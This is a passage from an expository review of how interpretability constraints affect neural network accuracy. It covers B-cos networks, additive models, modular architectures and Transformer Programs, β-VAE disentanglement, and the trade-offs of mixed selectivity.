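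When B is above 1, the unit responds strongly only if the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. Training therefore pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect, which makes them easier to read. For any one input, the cosine factor is a fixed number, so each layer is a matrix multiplication and a stack of layers reduces to a single matrix W(x), with output = W(x)x. *B-cosification* (2024), which converts existing networks to this form by fine-tuning, notes that this matrix accounts for the entire output because the network has no bias terms (constants added to a unit's output).

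However, the matrix W(x) changes with the input, so it can represent interactions. For example, exclusive-or can be written with W(x) = (x₂/2, x₁/2), which makes the product W(x)x equal to x₁x₂. Each input receives a contribution of x₁x₂/2, and the two add up exactly to the output, but calculating either contribution requires knowing both inputs. A reader can learn from such an explanation how the network divided up this answer, but not what would happen if one input changed.

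B-cos networks should therefore not lose much accuracy on tasks with strong interactions, and their losses seem to depend more on model size and training. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) converted many standard designs and tested them on ImageNet. Eleven convolutional networks (which scan an image with small filters) lost between 0.2 and 2.0 points of accuracy under a standard training schedule. Nine of the eleven were more accurate than ordinary versions that, like them, had no bias terms. Vision transformers lost 10.3 points at the smallest size, 5.2 at the next and 0.7 at the largest. The task was the same throughout, so it can't explain these differences. A likelier reason is that large models have spare capacity.

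The results for language are similar. In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted BERT, a language model often used for classification, to B-cos form. Accuracy fell by about 1 point on both news topics and hate speech, but by 4.2 points on the sentiment of film reviews (from 94.1% to 89.9%). Sentiment may depend more on interactions between words, as in "not good", but B-cos networks can represent such interactions. Further pretraining in B-cos form raised sentiment accuracy to 91.8%, so at least part of the loss came from too little training.

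Recent versions assign contributions to units other than pixels. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) divides a prediction about a molecule among its atoms, with small losses in accuracy. *FaCT* (2025) divides an image classifier's output among learned concepts.

The Backpack language model has the same structure. Its word-sense vectors are fixed, but their weights depend on the whole context, so words can interact through the weights. Gao, Meng and colleagues warn that a sum of fixed senses may still be too limited where senses combine in more complicated ways. Neither design can show how additive next-word prediction is, because both let the context set the weights.

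### Estimating interactions in advance

A developer who already has an accurate opaque model can estimate how much accuracy an additive one would lose before building it. One method is to fit simple curves to the opaque model's predictions instead of the original labels. The predictions contain no label noise, so the variance the curves can't explain is an estimate of the interaction share. *PDD-SHAP* (2022) uses the variance of each functional ANOVA term to estimate the strength of each interaction. For images, the masking test serves a similar purpose.

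Some methods use such estimates to design the readable model. CALM first trains XGBoost, then measures how much each input's effect varies with the other inputs, and adds extra curves only where the variation is large. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) takes its list of interactions from a pretrained tabular model, and the resulting additive models come closer to black-box accuracy.

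A low estimate of interactions can still be misleading. On a dataset of power-plant output, the CALM procedure found no interaction strong enough to justify a second curve. Yet adding pair terms reduced the additive model's error from 3.65 to 3.39, and XGBoost's error was 3.09, a 28% reduction in squared error from the additive model. CALM accepts extra curves only if they explain at least another 1% of the variance in XGBoost's predictions. When main effects explain nearly all the variance, interactions below that threshold can account for much of the remaining error. For tasks with little noise, it is therefore better to compare the interaction variance with the opaque model's error than with the total variance.

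The estimate also depends on the opaque model, because the method can't find an interaction that the model hasn't learned. A developer who ran the masking test on VGG-16 alone would have concluded that distant parts of an image hardly interact, but the deeper networks used such interactions and classified more images correctly.

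## Can the task be split into parts that exchange little information?

A task with many interactions can still suit a transparent model if most of them occur within separate parts. An engineer can then study one part at a time and follow only the few signals that pass between parts. Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called such systems nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts interact weakly but not negligibly. His example is an insulated building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Within hours the cubicles in each room reach almost the same temperature, so one thermometer per room is then enough, while differences between rooms last for days. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the other rooms only through their overall temperatures.

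### How much a split saves

A table that gives a yes/no answer for every setting of 20 binary inputs has 2^20 = 1,048,576 entries. Suppose the inputs fall into two groups of ten, each group determines one bit, and a fixed rule such as exclusive-or combines the two bits into the answer. Then two tables of 1,024 entries each are enough, for a total of 2,048.

Now suppose that k bits must pass from the first half to the second. The first half needs one table for its own answer and one for each bit it sends. The second half's table has to cover every combination of its ten inputs and the k incoming bits. The total is

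1,024 · (1 + k + 2^k),

which is 4,096 entries for one bit, 7,168 for two and 38,912 for five. Each further bit doubles the second half's table. At ten bits the second half can receive everything in the first half's inputs, its table alone has 1,048,576 entries, and the split saves nothing.

A learner that can fill in a table entry only from an example of that entry needs examples in proportion to the size of the table. A good split reduces the number of entries, so it also reduces estimation error. But this requires knowing the split, and there are 92,378 ways to divide 20 inputs into two groups of ten.

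Another of Simon's examples shows why finding the parts is a separate problem. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar trying combinations at random needs about fifty billion billion attempts. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 attempts are enough. The dials are separate in both cases, but without the clicks the burglar can't check each one separately.

A modular network can do badly because the task has no good division, or because training doesn't find the one that exists. Training can miss it because neural networks usually get feedback only on the whole answer. Better training methods can help only if a good division exists.

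### Modules for tasks with known parts

In theory, the right modules greatly reduce the number of examples a network needs. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, treat a network as a linear function of its weights, which is a common simplification. In their model, the number of examples an ordinary network needs for a given error grows exponentially with the number of dimensions along which the input varies. They then consider tasks of the form

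y(x) = (1/√k) · Σ yⱼ(Uⱼᵀx),

where each projection Uⱼ reduces the input to a few numbers and each of the k functions yⱼ sees only those numbers. For a network with matching modules, the number of examples depends on the number of parameters and not on the input's dimension. A plain count is less generous, because ten unrelated functions contain ten times as much to learn as one, but even that growth is far slower than exponential. The theory assumes that the modules' outputs add up, so it covers only tasks that are additive as well as separable.

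In their experiments, modules alone were not enough. On a regression task built from sine waves, an ordinary network did better than a modular one trained in the usual way, although the modular design matched the task. Boopathy and colleagues then devised a rule that chooses the modules' starting projections before training. It minimises

Σ‖θᵢ‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y,

where θᵢ are the weights module i would need to fit the training answers y, and the matrix K records how similar the examples look through the candidate projections. The idea is that wrong projections make the data harder to fit and so require larger weights. With this start, the modular network needed fewer examples than either alternative and did nearly as well as one given the true projections. Its need for data still grew with dimension, which Boopathy and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training. On a task that required classifying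 several small photographs at once, the same method also handled combinations of classes absent from training.

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 models to measure the difference between having a good division and finding it. They generated data from 2 to 32 rules. In the simplest version, each example contains two numbers and a label saying which rule applies, and each rule combines the numbers with different weights. They compared four designs:

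- a single ordinary network;
- a modular network with one module per rule, which learns from the whole input how much to rely on each module;
- a modular network that chooses modules from the rule label alone;
- a modular network whose designers assign each rule to its own module.

The network with assigned modules usually performed best, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. With enough capacity, the other three designs can represent all the same functions, so their disadvantage comes from training. The modular networks that had to learn the assignment only slightly outperformed the ordinary network. Some of their modules went unused while others covered several rules, and this got worse as the number of rules rose. A network did not reliably learn the right division even when it assigned modules using only the rule label. With few rules, ordinary networks often did as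 well as modular ones or better.

This is the clearest evidence that separability can keep the performance loss from a constraint small, but that separability alone isn't enough. Gao, Meng and colleagues likewise list the difficulty of optimising the routing between modules as a main drawback of modular language models. A mixture of experts must learn its routing in much the same way.

In a more recent experiment, the depth of the modules determined whether they did all the work intended for them. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes networks that had four modules alongside fully connected layers and learned four independent functions, each with one input. When the modules were at least two layers deep, each came to represent one complete function, even if the fully connected layers were deeper. Shallower modules were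 too weak for the task, so the network bypassed them by computing part of the functions in the fully connected layers.

### Transformer Programs

In a transformer, attention heads move information between positions in a text, and feed-forward layers process it at each position. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) constrains both so strictly that software can convert the trained network into an equivalent Python program. Each component reads a few named variables and writes one new variable to its own location. Some attention heads copy a value from a single position, and others count matching positions. Each feed-forward layer is a lookup table with two inputs. These constraints effectively limit how much information the parts exchange. In the main experiments, a typical variable has eight possible values, so a component passes on about three bits.

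At the start of training, a head may read a mixture of several variables. Training gradually sharpens this choice until each head reads exactly one. Friedman and colleagues tested the method on seven small tasks with at most 8 symbols, or 16 for brackets. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) repeated these tasks, added two versions of addition, and also counted how often the whole answer was correct, not just each token. The table gives percentages for the best models found. The last column includes changes to the training data, training procedure or model size.

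| Task | Tokens correct, 2023 | Tokens correct, 2026 | Whole answers correct, 2026 | Whole answers correct after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Sorting | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Histogram (how often each symbol occurs) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Double histogram (how many symbols are equally common) | 98.4 | 98.4 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
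| Matching one type of bracket | 99.3 | 99.9 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Matching two types of bracket | 99.1 | 99.4 | 95.8 | 96.5 |
| Ranking symbols by frequency | 75.7 | 82.9 | 16.5 | 57.6 |
| Addition | – | 75.1 | 2.7 | 76.3 |
| Addition with position hints | – | 91.5 | 39.7 | 84.2 |

Separability explains part of this pattern. When a network reverses a sequence, each output position depends on one symbol from one other position. In a histogram, each position depends on one count. To rank symbols by frequency, the network has to combine all the counts. Six symbols at about three bits per count make 18 bits, so a single table covering every case would have 2^18, or 262,144, entries. Lee and colleagues wrote a correct ranking program by hand, and its table grows roughly as N^V for sequences of length N and a vocabulary of V symbols. At 16 symbols and length 16, it would have about 18 billion billion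 entries. They don't claim their program is the smallest possible, and a longer chain of pairwise comparisons might avoid the large table.

Addition doesn't fit the pattern. Each column of a sum needs only its two digits and a one-bit carry, so a table of 200 entries covers any column. Yet the first addition models got fewer than 3% of answers entirely right. The format probably caused some of the difficulty. Answers start at the left, so which column a position represents depends on the lengths of the numbers and on the final carry. Training on a different mix of lengths, with more examples and some other changes, raised the score to 58.5%.

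Training caused much of the remaining loss. In one addition run, the network with soft choices got 90.5% of whole answers right, but the program extracted at the same moment got only 14.2% right. On the double histogram, all five runs exceeded 99.8% while their choices were still soft, but only one ended with a program that scored perfectly on the test, and the worst fell to 32%. The perfect program shows that the constraint allows good solutions. Friedman and colleagues also attributed their own failures to training, because for many tasks they could write a perfect program that training did not find.

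Ordinary transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most of the seven original tasks. The histogram tasks were exceptions, perhaps because Transformer Programs have counting built in. Both kinds of model did worse on inputs of up to 16 symbols, and worse still with a larger vocabulary, but performance dropped more for Transformer Programs. In the hardest setting, the gap exceeded 50 percentage points. The performance gap on short inputs is therefore a poor predictor of the gap on long ones.

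The constrained model beat an ordinary transformer on one language task, named-entity recognition, in which a model marks the words in a news article that name people, places or organisations. The Transformer Program had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 76.1, against 70.5 for the ordinary transformer. But the ordinary transformer was small and weak. A baseline that ignores context and gives each word its most common label from the training data scored 66.2. This suggests that the constraint did little harm because most labels depend mainly on the word itself, and nearby words such as "at" or "in" supply much of the remaining information. The constraint may also have reduced overfitting, since there were only 14,041 training sentences.

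The resulting code isn't always easy to understand. Lee and colleagues traced why a histogram program with a perfect test score failed on seven copies of the same symbol. The program counted to seven correctly but had no label for seven, because no training example used one. After they added examples with larger counts, all five retrained models were correct on all 335,922 inputs within the chosen limits. Their ranking programs, however, had over 2,000 lines and 96 attention and feed-forward components, and the researchers could explain particular mistakes but not recover the whole algorithm.

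Training without constraints sometimes produces a network that implements a simple program. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small trained transformers into RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to a transformer's, and searched each program for a short part that is enough to do the task. They often found one when the transformer also worked on inputs longer than its training inputs. For such tasks, ordinary training can find a readable solution, so the performance loss from imposing discrete steps during training may be avoidable.

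### Training a network to form clusters

Researchers can also encourage a network to form its own parts by penalising connections between groups of units. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a penalty and a clustered starting point made multi-layer perceptrons (simple fully connected networks) easier to divide, with little loss of accuracy. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends a related method to reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. The method gives each connection a length and penalises long ones, so units that work together tend to form local groups.

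However, a later paper, *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), reports that enforcing clusters reduces accuracy and doesn't give the modules meaningful roles. It proposes rewarding the network for using few modules on each input and different modules on different inputs. Modules trained this way came to respond to categories such as dogs or vehicles. Both papers could be right, because a penalty that works for a small perceptron may harm a network with a harder task.

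Dividing a network's connections also doesn't guarantee that its parts will do different things. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) varied how strongly two parts of a network were separated and found that even fairly strong separation may not affect what each part does. A clustering penalty can therefore reduce performance only slightly because the network satisfies it while still mixing its computations. In that case, the number of connections between clusters is a poor measure of transparency.

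### Goals that vary in a modular way

Research on evolution suggests why ordinary training often misses a good way to divide a task. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon simulated the evolution of logic circuits and small neural networks. When the goal stayed constant, the evolved circuits and networks were usually not modular. Even a network that starts out modular soon evolves connections that make it less modular but fitter, according to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, a 2007 paper that looks for the same effect in living cells. So keeping the modules under a constant goal would have reduced performance.

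Kashtan and Alon got a different result when they changed the goal every 20 generations, keeping the same sub-goals but combining them differently. The networks evolved a module for each sub-goal, and after each change evolution mostly rewired the connections between modules. Evolution was also faster than under a constant goal. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later reproduced both effects in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The review *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) adds that randomly varying goals did not produce modules and that modularity declined once the goals stopped varying.

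Other researchers found that varying goals are neither necessary for modularity nor always sufficient. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, modules arise because one set of genes has to produce new patterns of activity without disturbing old ones. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) describes an experiment in which networks evolved to detect objects on the left and right sides of an artificial retina. Penalizing connections made the networks both more modular and better at this separable task. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports simulations with alternating targets in which modularity did not increase under any settings tried, even when only half of the target changed.

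A developer who wants a network to find the parts of a task might therefore train it on many combinations of the same sub-tasks. Text may already provide some of this training, because it mixes arithmetic, grammar and facts about the world in many ways. Nobody has shown that this keeps the performance loss from modular constraints small in language models.

### Finding parts in trained networks

If an unconstrained network already divides its work, a modular constraint may require little change. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large models use distinct sets of components for different kinds of task, such as language, physical reasoning and social reasoning. It did not find this division in GPT-2 small, a much smaller model that performed at chance on most of the 46 tasks outside language. Whether a network shows the division therefore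 depends on its ability as well as on the task.

Whether a network appears to separate tasks also depends on whether researchers examine single units or combinations of units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) compares networks whose units have different response curves. With the softplus curve, 74% of units specialised in one of two tasks. With the tanh curve, individual units showed no clear division, but removing one set of directions that combine many units mainly harmed one task, and removing another set mainly harmed the other. A constraint that assigns whole units to modules could therefore reduce such a network's performance even though the network already separates the tasks.

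*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) requires a network's parts to be structurally separate and to preserve its behaviour. Some networks met both conditions, but the method failed on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, and on every image classifier tested. Image classes share features such as edges and textures, which separate modules would have to duplicate, and this could make dividing the network inefficient. However, the result for tanh networks is a reason to search combinations of units before concluding that image classifiers have no separable parts.

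## Do the underlying factors vary independently?

A disentangled representation, with one unit for each underlying factor, seems best suited to data whose factors vary independently, for example if green apples are as likely to be big as red ones. Real factors often vary together. Tall people tend to have long feet, so a network trained on photographs of people might use one unit for overall size. Making it represent height and foot length separately may then reduce performance, by an amount that depends on the constraint used.

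### How the β-VAE separates factors

The best-known method builds on the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each input into a short list of numbers, called the code, and then reconstructs the input from it. The encoder produces a mean and a spread for each number, and the decoder works from a random sample. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, gave one term of the training objective more weight. Their network maximises

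E[log p(x|z)] − β·KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where x is the input and z is the code. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of codes for this input, q(z|x), is from a fixed prior p(z). Under the prior, all units are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. Higgins and colleagues used 5 for pictures of chairs, 20 for faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities.

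A larger β can make reconstructions worse, for a reason that Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, set out. Averaged over the dataset, the divergence is the sum of two parts:

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)),

where q(z) is the distribution of codes across all inputs. Penalising the second part encourages independent units. The first part is the mutual information between input and code, which measures how much the code reveals about the input, so a larger β also makes the network discard information. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, measured which information survives. They gave a simplified model the true factors behind images of a single white shape and limited how much it could pass on. At 3.1 nats, the model reproduced only the shape's position. It added size by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8.

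Some of this loss is avoidable. Kim and Mnih kept the ordinary VAE penalty and added a separate one for dependence between units, which gave better disentanglement at the same reconstruction quality. Burgess and colleagues gradually increased the amount of information the code could carry during training. Kim and Mnih also found a flaw in Higgins and colleagues' transparency proxy, which tests whether a simple classifier can identify from the codes which factor the experimenter held fixed. One β-VAE scored 100% even though its code did not encode the shape's orientation, because the classifier could identify the missing factor by elimination.

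### Why data alone can't identify the factors

Suppose two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each follow a standard normal distribution. The rotated pair (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 is also independent and standard normal. A network that uses the rotated pair can generate the same images with the same probabilities, but each of its units mixes both factors. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any independent factors with a probability density. The images alone don't determine which version is right, so a method trained only on them needs built-in assumptions that happen to match the data.

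They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven datasets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. The researchers found no reliable way to recognise a good run without labels. The penalties made the sampled codes less correlated, as intended, but with most methods the mean codes, which researchers usually treat as the representation, became more correlated as the penalty grew. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that measures of disentanglement don't always agree with one another.

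When factors are independent, a disentangled code need not reduce performance, because it can reconstruct the images as well as any rotated code. But such a code is hard to find, much as modular networks often fail to find a division of the task even when one exists.

### Correlated factors

If the factors are correlated, the VAE's objective favours mixing them. Träuble, Creager and colleagues prove this for models with an independent prior in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2020). If such a model had one unit for height and one for foot length, it would generate short people with long feet too often and give too little probability to the people in the data. Under the assumptions of the proof, only a code that mixes the factors can reach the best possible likelihood.

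When each input reveals its factors exactly, the smallest possible loss from keeping them separate is the mutual information between the factors. For two normal factors with correlation ρ, that is −½·ln(1 − ρ²) nats per example, or 0.14 nats at ρ = 0.5 and 0.83 at ρ = 0.9. This loss comes from the independent prior, so a model whose prior allowed the units to depend on one another could keep one factor per unit without this loss.

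Träuble and colleagues tested the effect on pictures of 3D shapes by correlating one pair of factors, the object's size and the viewing angle. A parameter σ sets how far the two can depart from a straight-line relationship, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. The second column below, calculated from their formula, shows how often the rarest combinations occur relative to the most common ones. The other columns show how hard it is to separate a pair of factors in the code.

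| σ | Frequency of rarest combinations | Entanglement of size and angle | Median of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.000004 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| No correlation | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Weak correlation between the factors did little harm. But as the correlation gets stronger, some combinations of factor values also nearly disappear from the data, so this experiment can't show whether the stronger correlation or the loss of those combinations matters more.

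### The range condition

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) separate the two explanations in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, with a theory of when a network will use one unit per factor even with no penalty on dependence. They study a linear autoencoder in which, as in biology, neurons can't fire at negative rates and firing uses energy. Ordinary neural networks often have similar constraints, such as ReLU units, which never output negative values, and weight decay, which penalises large weights.

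The network receives the factors s, encodes them as z = W_in·s + b_in with every entry of z at least zero, and recovers them exactly as s = W_out·z + b_out. Among all networks that do this, the theory finds the one that minimises

⟨‖z‖²⟩ + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²),

which is the average squared activity plus a penalty on the weights. There are more units than factors, so any mixing has a different cause from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

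Take two uncorrelated factors with mean zero and a minimum of −1. A unit that tracks only s₁ needs a bias of 1 to stay non-negative. Its output is s₁ + 1, and its average squared activity is the variance of s₁ plus 1. Two separate units therefore use the two variances plus 2. A mixed unit with output s₁ + s₂ + b uses the same two variances plus b², so only the biases matter. The mixed unit's bias has to offset the lowest value that the sum can take:

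- If both factors can be at their minimum together, the sum falls to −2. The mixed unit needs a bias of 2 and an energy of 4, against 2 for the separate units.
- If the sum never falls below −1, the mixed unit needs a bias of only 1 and an energy of 1, so mixing wins.

The two options break even when the lowest sum is −√2, or about −1.41.

Correlation can't distinguish these cases. If the data consist of the four points (±1, ±1) in equal numbers, both factors can reach −1 together, and separate units work better. If the points are instead (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the sum never falls below −1, and mixing works better. The correlation is zero in both datasets.

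A mixed unit can't fully replace the separate ones, because you can't recover two numbers from their sum. So the proof starts from a fully separated code and moves a small part of each factor's encoding into a new mixed unit. A small enough change has almost no effect on the weight penalty, so if it reduces activity, the separated code is not optimal. If no such change reduces activity, the separated code is optimal, because it also minimises the weight penalty.

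The general condition applies after subtracting each factor's mean and, where necessary, reversing its sign so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The best network then has at most one factor per unit if and only if

(min wᵀs)² + Σ_{j≠k} w_j·w_k·⟨s_j·s_k⟩ > Σ_j (w_j·min s_j)²

for every set of weights w that combines two or more factors. The minima are over the dataset, and ⟨s_j·s_k⟩ is the average product of two factors. The left side is the energy from the mixed unit's bias plus the effect of correlations on its activity. The right side is the energy from the biases of the separate units. The condition doesn't contain λ, so it stays the same however heavily the network penalises weights.

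The condition also has a geometric form. If each example is a point with one factor on each axis, the convex hull of the examples is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. The factors get separate units if and only if this hull encloses the ellipse yᵀF⁻¹y = 1, where F is a matrix with the squared minima on its diagonal and −⟨s_j·s_k⟩ everywhere else. For the two four-point datasets above, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The square with corners at (±1, ±1) encloses this circle, but the diamond formed by the other four points lies inside it.

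Correlation tilts and narrows the ellipse without changing how far it extends along each axis, so a dataset with a point at every corner of its range always encloses the ellipse. Dorrell and colleagues prove that factors separate whenever all combinations of their extreme values occur, however strongly the factors are correlated. Height and foot length, for example, would separate if the data included some very short people with very long feet and some very tall people with very short feet, as well as the two more usual combinations.

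For some data, the equation describes an unbounded curve instead of an ellipse. Dorrell and colleagues conclude that the network must then mix the factors, which seems too strong. For example, two yes/no factors that are each present in 10% of examples, with a correlation of one third, produce an unbounded curve, but all four combinations occur and the inequality holds for every w.

### Tests in nonlinear networks

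Dorrell and colleagues tested the idea on a small ReLU network that took as input a 9 by 9 image with a single lit pixel. The network had to output which of nine regions contained the pixel and its position within that region. The hidden units mixed these two factors without the constraints on activity and weights, but separated them when the constraints were applied and the training data included all 81 combinations.

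The researchers then made the two factors dependent in different ways. Removing several combinations from one corner of the range made many units mixed, but removing just one combination did not. Removing combinations along the diagonals, or repeating some to create a correlation, caused much less mixing at the same level of statistical dependence. They found the same pattern in a nonlinear autoencoder and in a model trained on realistic images.

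The theory also accounts for two experiments on grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at certain places. In one, the rewards stayed in the same places all day, and the cells came to encode a mixture of position and reward. In the other, periods of fixed rewards alternated with periods of randomly placed rewards, and the cells continued to encode position alone. Dorrell and colleagues reproduced both results in a simulated network. As they increased the share of rooms with fixed rewards, its units encoded position and reward separately until every room had fixed rewards.

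The theory assumes perfect reconstruction, which gives very rare examples unrealistic influence. In a dataset with four corners, one of which made up 1% of examples, the network kept the factors separate only when reconstruction errors carried a large penalty. With a smaller penalty, it reconstructed the rare corner inaccurately and mixed the factors. The exact condition covers only linear networks, factors that are single numbers, and energy measured by squared activity. For many other measures of activity, and for factors such as angles that need two numbers, Dorrell and colleagues prove only that a full range of combinations is enough to separate the factors.

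A missing corner means that a disentangled network needs more energy, because separate units need more activity. This doesn't by itself make the network less accurate, since the separated and mixed codes both reconstruct the factors perfectly, but it could if the network's activity is limited. The theory also gives the network the true factors as inputs, so it doesn't explain how to find them in pixels. It is consistent with the impossibility proof of Locatello and colleagues, because non-negative units and an energy limit are built-in assumptions of the kind that proof requires.

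The effect of correlated factors depends on which constraint the network is trained under. A VAE with an independent prior loses likelihood whenever encoding the factors in separate units would make those units correlated. A non-negative network with an energy penalty can keep the same factors separate without extra penalty if unusual combinations of them occur often enough.

### Learning later tasks

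Disentanglement could also improve performance if separate factors are easier to learn from. Locatello and colleagues tested this with the simple task of predicting the factors themselves from the code. They divided each model's accuracy after 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios.

*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) reports a more favourable result on a harder task, puzzles based on a well-known intelligence test. Each puzzle is a 3 by 3 grid of pictures with one missing, and the network chooses the missing picture from six candidates. To choose correctly, it must work out which factors, such as colour or size, stay constant along each row. The researchers trained 3,600 reasoning networks on the codes of 360 disentanglement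 models.

Early in training, networks with more disentangled codes were more accurate. By the end, the link between disentanglement and accuracy was no longer strong, and the quality of the code's image reconstructions predicted accuracy better. The advantage was clearest in the first 20,000 training steps, which already used 640,000 new puzzles (32 per step). *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment with models that learned from pairs of related images, and also found a benefit only when training data were limited.

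These results fit the earlier account of estimation error. A disentangled code makes the right rule easier to find but adds no information, so a network with enough examples can also learn the rule from a mixed code. With plentiful data, performance depends on whether the code keeps the information the task requires, and a heavy β penalty can remove some of it.

Evidence on transfer, where a network applies what it learned in one setting to another, is harder to interpret. Burgess and colleagues cite work in which β-VAE codes helped robot-control policies transfer from simulation to the real world. Locatello and colleagues reply that it isn't clear whether disentanglement caused such gains.

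Disentanglement is also not always necessary for handling new combinations. Träuble and colleagues examined a model with two units that each mixed object size with viewing angle. The model could still reconstruct combinations of size and angle that had practically zero probability in its training data. The codes in the two units formed a slanted grid, and the codes for unseen combinations extended the grid in the right directions. The network had learned the structure of the two factors, but a person could not read either factor from a single unit.

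A little supervision can help models separate the factors again. With 100 labelled examples, Träuble and colleagues reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17 under the strongest correlation, and from 0.26 to 0.10 under the next strongest. When they trained models on pairs of images that differed in one factor, the models often separated the factors perfectly, even under strong correlation. For these image sets, a readable code mainly required information about the factors rather than a loss of accuracy.

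Training on many tasks may provide some of the same information, because different tasks require different combinations of factors. Dorrell and colleagues cite several studies in which networks trained on a wide range of cognitive tasks developed specialised components on their own. However, a specialised component can consist of many units, so these results do not show that each unit represents a single factor.

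### The case for mixed units

Many neurons in the brain respond to combinations of variables, a property called mixed selectivity. Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and others argued in 2013 that this gives the brain flexibility. A linear readout, meaning a downstream neuron that can only weight and add its inputs, can learn many more rules if those inputs include nonlinear mixtures of the variables.

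Two yes/no factors have four combinations, and there are 16 possible rules for sorting those combinations into two classes. A linear readout from two separate units, one for each factor, can produce 14 of these rules, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. Adding a unit that responds to the product of the factors makes all 16 possible. With four factors, a linear readout from separate units can produce only 1,882 of 65,536 rules, or about 3%. The code would need at least 15 units to make them all possible.

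This flexibility makes it harder to generalise. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, describe a range of codes. At one end, random mixtures of variables let a readout learn almost any rule, but what it learns from some combinations helps little with others. At the other end, a code that keeps only the answer to one task generalises well but is useless for other tasks. Disentangled codes lie in between, because they preserve several variables and a rule learned on some combinations can still extend to new ones.

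How much disentanglement lowers accuracy should therefore depend on what comes after the constrained layer. If a linear readout comes next and the answer depends on interactions between factors, representing the factors in separate units can reduce accuracy severely. If several unconstrained layers follow, they can compute the interactions, so the disentangled layer need not lower accuracy. However, a reader who understands that layer still has to work out what the later layers do.

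Only nonlinear mixing of factors lets a linear readout implement more rules. A rotated code, in which each unit is a weighted sum of factors, supports the same rules as a code with a separate unit for each factor, because the readout can undo the rotation. Ostojic and Fusi define a disentangled code as one in which different variables vary along perpendicular directions, which need not line up with single neurons. This geometry can help generalisation whether or not the directions line up with units, though lining them up makes the code easier to read.

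Dorrell and colleagues point out that mixed selectivity can also have causes unrelated to flexibility. It can save energy when some combinations of factors never occur, and it can appear by mistake when an analysis leaves out a factor. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but could take any combination, and each unit came to follow a single object. When they analysed the network as if they knew about only two objects, the units that followed the third seemed to respond to a mixture of the other two.

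## How much do different tasks need the same features?

Two tasks can need the same features (properties of the input that a network represents and uses) even if they exchange no information. A shared network learns these features once, such as the edges and textures common to many image classes, but separate modules must each learn their own copy. Using separate modules should therefore reduce performance more when the tasks have more features in common.

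### Counting the duplicates

Suppose 20 tasks need 100 features each. If 80 of these are common to all the tasks, a shared network needs 80 + 20 × 20 = 480 features. Separate modules need 20 × 100 = 2,000, about 4.2 times as many. If only 10 are common, the shared network needs 10 + 20 × 90 = 1,810, and the ratio is about 1.1.

For T tasks that have a share s of their features in common, the ratio is

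1 / (1 − s + s/T).

As the number of tasks grows, this ratio approaches 1/(1 − s), which is 5 when 80% of the features are common, 2 when half are, and 1.1 when 10% are. Duplication therefore makes the network much larger only when tasks overlap heavily. If the network can't grow beyond 480 features, each of the 20 modules would get only 24 of the 100 it needs.

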